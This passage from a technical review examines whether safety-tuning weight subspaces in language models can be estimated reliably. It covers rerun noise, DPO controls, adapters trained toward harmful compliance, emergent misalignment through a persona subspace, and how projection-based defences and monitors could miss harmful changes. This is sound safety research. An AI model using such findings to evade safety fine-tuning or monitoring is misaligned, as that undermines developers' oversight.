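Noise could also change the ranking in Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety update overlaps with the useful update by 0.30 and with the harmful update by 0.20. If reruns of the useful update overlap with each other by 0.5 and reruns of the harmful update by only 0.2, dividing each overlap with the safety update by the square root of the corresponding rerun overlap gives 0.42 and 0.45. The harmful update would then be slightly closer to the safety update. The safety update's own rerun overlap doesn't affect the ranking because correcting for it scales both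 values equally.

Ponkshe and colleagues report no reruns of any update, so nobody can apply the correction to their results. They give the overlaps only as plots. Repeating the useful and harmful runs would be enough to correct the ranking for the safety-tuned models. For the official models, the ranking of the useful–harmful and alignment–harmful pairs depends on the overlap between reruns of the useful update and between reruns of the alignment update. Only the developer could rerun the alignment update. None of this affects the projection results, which measure behaviour directly.

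### Preferences that teach nothing

Two datasets differ in their text as well as in what a model learns from them. Altaf avoids this problem with a DPO control that keeps the text of the preference data the same but makes the preferences meaningless.

The real run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. On about 190 held-out pairs, the real model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, and a second real run reached 74%. The control favoured it 51% of the time, which is about chance.

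| Pair of runs | Overlap of top 16 output directions | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real DPO, two runs | 0.28 | 0.084 | 16% |
| First real run and swapped control | 0.27 | 0.040 | 100% |
| Second real run and swapped control | not reported | 0.001 | 16% |

The control overlaps with the real run almost as much as another real run does. The difference of 0.01, summed over 16 directions, gives a total squared cosine of 0.16, about a sixth of what one perfectly recurring direction would contribute. Nearly all the recurrence in this subspace therefore seems to have causes other than the preferences.

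The comparison isn't quite fair, because the control uses all of the first run's pairs, while the two real runs share only 16% of their pairs. The extra shared text could raise the control's overlap with the first run and hide a real effect of the preferences. The overlap between the control and the second real run would be a better comparison, and Altaf could calculate it from the existing checkpoints.

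The signed cosine does separate the runs. To see why in a simple model, let A be the total change from the half of the pairs that keep their labels and B the change from the half whose labels Altaf swapped. Swapping a pair's labels roughly reverses its effect, so the real update is A + B and the control is A − B. Their inner product is ‖A‖² − ‖B‖², which is close to zero if A and B are similar in size. But the two updates can still have the same output directions.

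In this model, the control should also have a cosine near zero with the second real run, which is consistent with the measured value of 0.001. Its cosine of 0.040 with the first run suggests some agreement that doesn't depend on the labels.

The cosine of 0.084 between the real runs isn't a clean measure of learned preferences either, because the runs share 16% of their training pairs. If every pair had an independent effect of equal size, that overlap alone could produce a cosine of up to 0.16. A second real run with entirely different pairs would remove this problem. Altaf also warns against attributing the cosine entirely to the preference signal, since there is only one control run, on one model.

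A subspace has no sign, so an update that teaches refusals and one that removes them can have the same subspace. This is a serious problem for safety work. Ponkshe and colleagues reverse the alignment update to represent a move towards harm, but this doesn't change the overlaps they measure. A harmful update could also use the same output direction as alignment training but act on different inputs.

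A simple calculation keeps this information. If ΔW₁ has singular values σᵢ and singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, compute

cᵢ = uᵢᵀΔW₂vᵢ/σᵢ.

A value near 1 means the second update maps input vᵢ to output uᵢ as strongly as the first. A value near −1 means it reverses the effect, and a value near 0 means this input–output pair doesn't recur. The sum of σᵢ²cᵢ is the inner product of the two updates, so these scores show which directions account for the signed cosine. Ideally, a safety direction would have positive scores across reruns of safety training, negative scores for harmful fine-tuning and scores near zero for unrelated tasks.

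### Evidence that objectives are separable

The strongest evidence that safety training changes weights in a distinct way comes from LoRA adapters. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, reversed the preferences in HH-RLHF and used DPO to train adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Eight adapters learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. All the adapters had the same settings, and the two groups differed only in which part of the dataset they used.

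A classifier separated the two groups perfectly using the singular values and directions of their updates, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random adapter from one group above a random adapter from the other, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.50 with the query matrices alone and 0.83 with the value matrices alone, although the interval for the value matrices runs from 0.25 to 1.00.

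The strongest axis of variation among the DPO adapters, which accounted for 20.6% of the variance, separated the groups perfectly and was unrelated to training length. The groups also differed in behaviour. On 330 harmful instructions, the harmful-preference adapters complied 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 15.3% for the unhelpful-preference adapters and 11.2% for adapters from ordinary SFT.

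But the classifier may have learned to recognise particular training runs. Paul trained all the DPO adapters with the same seed on only 200 examples, varying the number of steps from 50 to 2,000. Adapters in the same group are therefore likely to resemble one another even if the objective has no consistent effect on the weights. The test set for this comparison also contained only five adapters. A better test would be to train several adapters on separate samples of the harmlessness data. If a classifier could distinguish those equally well, its success would be little evidence that it had detected the objective.

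The result also did not hold for adapters that Paul made without training, by computing a direction in the model's activations and inserting it into the LoRA matrices. A classifier trained to detect the DPO adapters scored every inserted adapter below every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. However, the inserted adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so the failure may not apply to other methods that work properly.

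Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show that safety has a separate subspace, because two updates can lie along the same directions but differ in sign or strength, as those from the real and swapped DPO runs appear to. The classifier could tell them apart, but a projector onto the shared directions would keep both.

Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that the LSSF subspace is isolated from the model's general abilities. In their jailbreak experiment, the projected part of an update gave the same refusal rate as the full update without damaging reasoning as the full update did. This is the best behavioural evidence for isolation discussed here. Ponkshe and colleagues' results don't directly contradict it, because LSSF takes its subspace from activations on harmful prompts, and these directions could be more specific to safety than the strongest directions of a weight difference.

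This test also lacks a control that uses a random subspace of the same rank. Any small part of an update is likely to do less damage than the whole, and the original model already refused most of the harmful requests, so a random projection might do about as well.

### A subspace that matters only in the activations

A direction in a model's activations can control a behaviour even when fine-tuning does not change the weights along that direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows this for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

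Nadaf extracted a "persona" subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the difference in activations to obtain a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subject areas. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, against a chance level of 0.0008. Their shared eight-dimensional core overlapped by only 0.18 with a core built the same way for writing style.

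Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed the subspace either from the activations on every forward pass or from the gradient used to update the weights.

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Activations: none | 27.7% |
| Activations: persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Activations: random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Weight gradient: none | 26.7% |
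| Weight gradient: persona subspace removed | 26.6% |
| Weight gradient: only persona subspace kept | 11.5% |

Adding the subspace to the activations of the original model also produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same size did not. But filtering the weight gradient had no measurable effect. Fine-tuning can evidently cause misalignment without writing directly along these directions. It could change other outputs that later layers turn into the same persona activations, which only removing the subspace from the activations would prevent.

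In the activation experiments, the adapters covered seven types of weight matrix, but in the gradient experiments they covered only the two types that write to the residual stream, the running total of activations passed between layers. Nadaf therefore compares each intervention with its own control.

The activation result also does not show that the subspace is specific to safety. Removing the subspace stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice as well, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. The subspace might therefore carry a general ability to adopt a character, including a misaligned one.

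Nadaf combined the updates of three published misaligned models into an eight-dimensional subspace and prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights within it. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers, measured in log-probability, by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The statistical evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.033 when test items are the unit of analysis and 0.052 when prompts are. The constraint also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a harmful character on request, whereas the random constraint did not.

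A subspace found in the activations is therefore a poor guide to which weight directions to protect. Paul also reports that weight and activation directions for the same objective are almost perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.098. But that comparison can't settle the question, because the activation directions are in the space of hidden states, while the weight directions are outputs of the query and value matrices, which have their own coordinates.

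### Removing what other fine-tuning shares

Activation studies can remove general effects by subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the activations of base and aligned models on harmful prompts, with the same chat formatting for both. The strongest direction of the difference mostly reflected a shift that also occurred on harmless prompts. Its cosine with the known refusal direction (the difference between an aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts) was only 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.39 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Subtracting the average harmless-prompt shift raised these cosines to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50.

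A direction's strength was also a poor predictor of its effect. In Llama, removing the strongest direction lowered the refusal rate from 97% to 84%, but the rate was 99% after removing the second strongest. Low rank doesn't show that a subspace is specific to safety either, because Nakamura found similarly low ranks for unrelated contrasts such as English versus French.

Simple subtraction would work much less well for weight updates. Altaf's SFT and Wikipedia runs share output directions, but these have different inputs or signs in each update. Subtracting one matrix from the other would therefore leave those directions in place and add the second run's noise.

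It makes more sense to project out the top output directions of control fine-tunes without safety content. If P_C is the projector onto those directions, then (I − P_C)ΔW is the part of a safety update outside them. P_C should be estimated from several runs, because a single run's estimate only partly captures the directions that the runs share. On Qwen, the overlap of 0.30 between the Wikipedia reruns implies that projecting out one run's estimate would leave nearly half the squared length of each shared direction.

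This would also remove any part of safety that uses the same directions as ordinary learning, and Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that this part may be large. If the remaining directions recur across safety reruns and affect harmful updates more than useful ones, the evidence that they are specific to safety would be much stronger than it is for the top directions of ΔW. If none of them recur, or if removing them does not affect refusals, the original subspace was probably stable for reasons unrelated to safety.

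## What estimation error does to projections and edits

A safety method uses an estimate P̂ of the true projector P onto the top-k subspace of the signal. If P̂ differs from P, the method keeps, removes or amplifies the wrong part of an update D.

### From angles to errors

Replacing P with P̂ changes the projected update by (P̂ − P)D. As Chen and colleagues note, the Frobenius norm of a product is at most the spectral norm of one factor times the Frobenius norm of the other. For P̂ − P, the spectral norm is the sine of the largest principal angle, ‖sin Θ‖₂, so

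‖(P̂ − P)D‖_F ≤ ‖sin Θ‖₂ ‖D‖_F.

The same bound holds for a method that removes the subspace, because (I − P̂)D and (I − P)D differ by the same matrix with its sign reversed. If the largest angle is 30°, the error is at most half the norm of D. But if the estimate completely misses even one true direction, the sine of the largest angle is 1 and the bound is useless.

An average is more informative. Suppose the squared norm of D is spread evenly over all m output dimensions. The squared Frobenius norm of P̂ − P is 2k(1 − o), where o is the overlap between the estimated and true subspaces, so the expected squared error is

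2k(1 − o)/m · ‖D‖²_F.

The part of D inside the true subspace has an expected squared norm of k/m · ‖D‖²_F. At an overlap of 0.5, the error is therefore as large as the part the method is meant to isolate. Below 0.5, removing the estimated subspace from D leaves it further from the intended result, on average, than making no edit.

### What removal leaves behind

Now take a unit vector drawn evenly from the true subspace. It can be written as x = Uz, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of that subspace and z is a random unit vector with k entries. The average squared length of P̂x is

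tr(UᵀP̂U)/k = ‖ÛᵀU‖²_F/k = o,

so removing the estimated subspace leaves a share 1 − o of the squared length.

Under the spiked model, the subspace estimated from one of Altaf's DPO reruns on Qwen2.5-0.5B has an overlap of about 0.53 with the true subspace, so removing it would leave 47% of the squared length. An overlap of 0.9 would leave 10%. The remaining length, which determines the size of a layer's output, would be 69% in the first case and 32% in the second.

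An estimate can capture some directions much less accurately than it does on average. With 16 directions, an estimate with an overlap of 0.9 could still miss the one that refusals mainly depend on.

Estimation errors compound when a method projects both sides. If the estimated left and right subspaces each have an overlap of 0.53 with the true ones, and their errors are unrelated, a two-sided projection keeps only 28% of the squared norm of an update that lies inside both true subspaces.

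### How many directions to keep

A larger k covers more of the true subspace but also blocks more useful learning. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace of an m-dimensional space contains k/m of any fixed vector's squared length, whether the vector is useful or harmful. Random directions therefore restrict harmful updates and ordinary fine-tuning equally, in proportion to k.

Suppose there are 16 true directions in 4,096 dimensions, and the top 16 estimated directions cover 53% of their squared length. If all further estimated directions are no better than random, keeping 500 instead of 16 raises the coverage only to 59%. It also raises the share of an unrelated, evenly spread update that falls inside the estimated subspace from 0.4% to 12%. Covering 90% of the true subspace would take about 3,200 directions.

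Real singular vectors beyond the first 16 may do better, because some contain signal that the first 16 missed. Someone who has repeated the run can check this by measuring how much of the second run's top-16 subspace lies in the first run's top-k subspace as k grows. Once this overlap rises no faster than it would for random directions, increasing k adds dimensions without adding signal.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) offers some evidence of such a limit in practice. It compares a model's refusal accuracy before and after fine-tuning for several projection ranks. Raising the rank at first preserved more refusals, but going beyond 64 helped little. Random directions should have kept helping in proportion to their number, so the plateau suggests that the first 64 were better than random. The method's benefit may not generalize, though. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran it with its recommended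 settings on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 71.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA.

### Hard cutoffs and weights

A hard projector gives every kept direction a weight of 1, however inaccurate it is. To find better weights, let aᵢ² = ‖Pûᵢ‖² be the share of estimated direction ûᵢ that lies in the true subspace. The squared Frobenius distance between the weighted sum Σ wᵢûᵢûᵢᵀ and P is

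k + Σ (wᵢ² − 2wᵢaᵢ²),

which is smallest when wᵢ = aᵢ². A direction that is 60% accurate should get a weight of 0.6. If the only choice is between 1 and 0, keeping a direction is better than dropping it only if aᵢ² is above one half.

Safe LoRA's weighting by squared singular value correctly favors stronger directions, but by too much. For signals of strength 1.5 and 5 in a square spiked matrix, the squared cosines are 0.56 and 0.96, so the stronger direction should get 1.7 times the weight of the weaker one. Squared singular values would give it 5.8 times as much.

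A rerun gives a direct estimate of the best weight. If both runs are equally accurate, ‖U₂ᵀûᵢ‖² is about aᵢ⁴, so the best weight is about ‖U₂ᵀûᵢ‖, the length of the direction's projection onto the other run's subspace. For a subspace of 16 directions in 896 dimensions, a random direction's projection would have a length of about 0.13, so values near that should count as zero.

To improve a fine-tuned model's performance, *POME* (2025) makes the opposite choice. It drops the weak directions of the update and makes the remaining singular values equal. In the spiked model, this would amplify the least accurate of the directions it keeps.

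CSULoRA shrinks each block outside its subspaces according to the block's share of the squared norm, which makes it more tolerant of estimation error than a hard projection. In the example with an overlap of 0.53 on both sides, its formula would keep about 52% of the squared norm, compared with 28% for the hard projection. But it applies the same rule to harmful directions outside the subspace as to safe directions that the estimate missed.

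### The Timber test

An edit that selects directions by strength can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the selection. Altaf tested this on *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method meant to improve a model's general performance, not its safety. *Timber* subtracts the base model's weights from the instruct model's and computes the effective rank of the difference. It keeps that many top directions at full strength and multiplies the rest by a factor λ, with 0.2 as the recommended value.

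The reported gains, averaged over five benchmarks, ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 points for seven Llama and Qwen models. One of the largest gains on a single benchmark was for Qwen3-0.6B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. That result used λ = 0.8, the mildest setting tested. At λ = 0.2, the same model's five-benchmark average rose by only 0.3 points.

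Their other results also suggest that some of these gains are due to chance. On Qwen3-8B, they tried eight simple cutoffs that removed between 0.4% and 5% of the squared norm. The average scores ranged from 73.8 to 74.6 with no clear trend. That range is about as large as Timber's gain on the same model, from 74.1 to 74.8.

Altaf applied Timber to Qwen3-0.6B and compared it with two larger edits on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. One edit halved every direction beyond a cutoff based on stable rank, and the other scaled the whole update by a factor that averaged 0.75. The sizes in the table follow from the share of the squared norm that each edit shrinks.

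| Edit | Size of the change, relative to the update | Change in accuracy, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 8% | 0.0 | −0.8 to +0.8 |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | 5% | +0.7 | 0.0 to +1.6 |
| Stable-rank cutoff, rest halved | 38% | +0.6 | −0.5 to +1.7 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 25% | +3.4 | +2.4 to +4.5 |

Timber had no detectable effect at its recommended setting. Scaling down the whole update did better than either method of choosing directions, so on this benchmark the gain came from making the update smaller.

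Uniform scaling doesn't reliably improve performance either. On GPQA-Diamond it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, although the interval includes zero. Wu and colleagues found that a factor of 0.95 helped Llama-3.2-1B slightly, but performance fell quickly as the factor got smaller.

Altaf didn't reproduce Timber's five-point gain on GPQA-Diamond. All three values of λ changed accuracy by less than one point, with intervals of about ±3 points, so a small gain remains possible. Altaf also used different prompts and a shorter answer limit.

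Rounding also distorts such a small edit. When the edited model ran in bf16, the rounding error was 16% of the intended change at λ = 0.2 and 25% at λ = 0.5. The error is about the same absolute size in both cases, but the intended change shrinks as λ grows, so at λ = 0.8 the error would be roughly 60% of the intended change.

### Controls of equal size

An edit therefore needs a control of equal size, but "size" can mean the norm of the update that remains or the norm of the change. Altaf's factor of 0.75 matches the norm that remains after the stable-rank edit, but matching the norm that remains after Timber at λ = 0.2 would require a factor of about 0.995, and Altaf found that bf16 erased 88% of such a small change. Matching the norm of the change instead would require a factor of about 0.92, which Altaf did not test.

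*The Geometry of Learning* (2026) scales the control edits for each weight matrix to match the Frobenius norm of the edit under test. It draws eight random directions from each of three families, so one unusual draw can't determine the result.

A control's direction matters as well as its size. When Altaf added a random update to the Qwen3-0.6B base model, with the same norm in every matrix as the real post-training update, GSM8K accuracy fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. An edit that outperforms a random edit of equal size may therefore still be no better than shrinking the update.

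Projecting out a random subspace usually removes much less of the update D than projecting out the same number of strong directions, so it does not control for the size of the change. A control of equal size is to multiply D by 1 − √q, where q is the share of D's squared norm that the original projection removes. For q = 4%, the factor is 0.8. The random subspace is still useful for showing how much protection comes from rank alone.

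### A behavioural test across reruns

With two reruns of the safety training, a user can test directly whether estimation error matters for behaviour:

1. Train two aligned models from the same base, with different seeds and data samples. Estimate a rank-k subspace from each and measure their overlap.
2. Fine-tune both aligned models on the same mixture of useful and harmful examples, with several seeds.
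3. Apply the same projection to every fine-tuning update, using each estimated subspace in turn. Repeat with several random subspaces of rank k and with uniform scaling of equal size.
4. Measure how often each model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it performs the useful task.

Applying each subspace to both models is important because the first subspace contains noise that is also in the first model's weights, so it may work better on that model than on the second.

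Refusal rates alone can be too coarse a measure. Nadaf found that a judge model used only about ten different scores, so the rate of misaligned answers largely reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. Nadaf's main measure was the difference in log-probability between a prepared misaligned answer and an aligned one. A refusal test could compare a prepared refusal with a compliant answer in the same way.

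The user should also decide in advance how small a difference must be for two conditions to count as equal. With 500 separate prompts per condition and refusal rates near 50%, the 95% interval for a difference is about ±6 percentage points, so a real difference of five points could easily miss statistical significance.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both subspaces beat both controls on refusals, and their overlap is high | The subspace is stable and matters for refusals |
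| Both beat the controls equally well, but their overlap is low | Different subspaces can do the same job, or a small shared part does all the work |
| Each subspace works only on its own model | The useful directions are specific to one run |
| Both beat random subspaces but not uniform scaling | The projection works by shrinking the update |
| Neither beats random subspaces | Any protection comes from the rank |
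| Refusals improve, but the task score falls more than under uniform scaling | The subspace also contains directions that the task needs |

Different subspaces could plausibly produce the same behaviour, since LoRA runs with quite different weights can be joined by a straight line with almost no rise in loss. To find out why two subspaces behave alike, the user can split the first into directions that recur in the second run and directions that don't, then test each part against a control of equal size. If the recurring part works as well as the whole, the user can drop the rest. If both parts work, the projection may still be useful, but neither subspace contains everything relevant to safety, and a monitor that covers only one could miss harmful changes in the other.

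A successful edit may also be temporary. Nadaf tried three weight edits on models that were already misaligned, and none removed the tendency. After the most precise edit, misalignment reappeared at the same threshold as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the activation pattern that carried it had re-formed inside the subspace the edit had cleared. It is therefore worth repeating the behavioural measurements under stronger attacks and after further fine-tuning.
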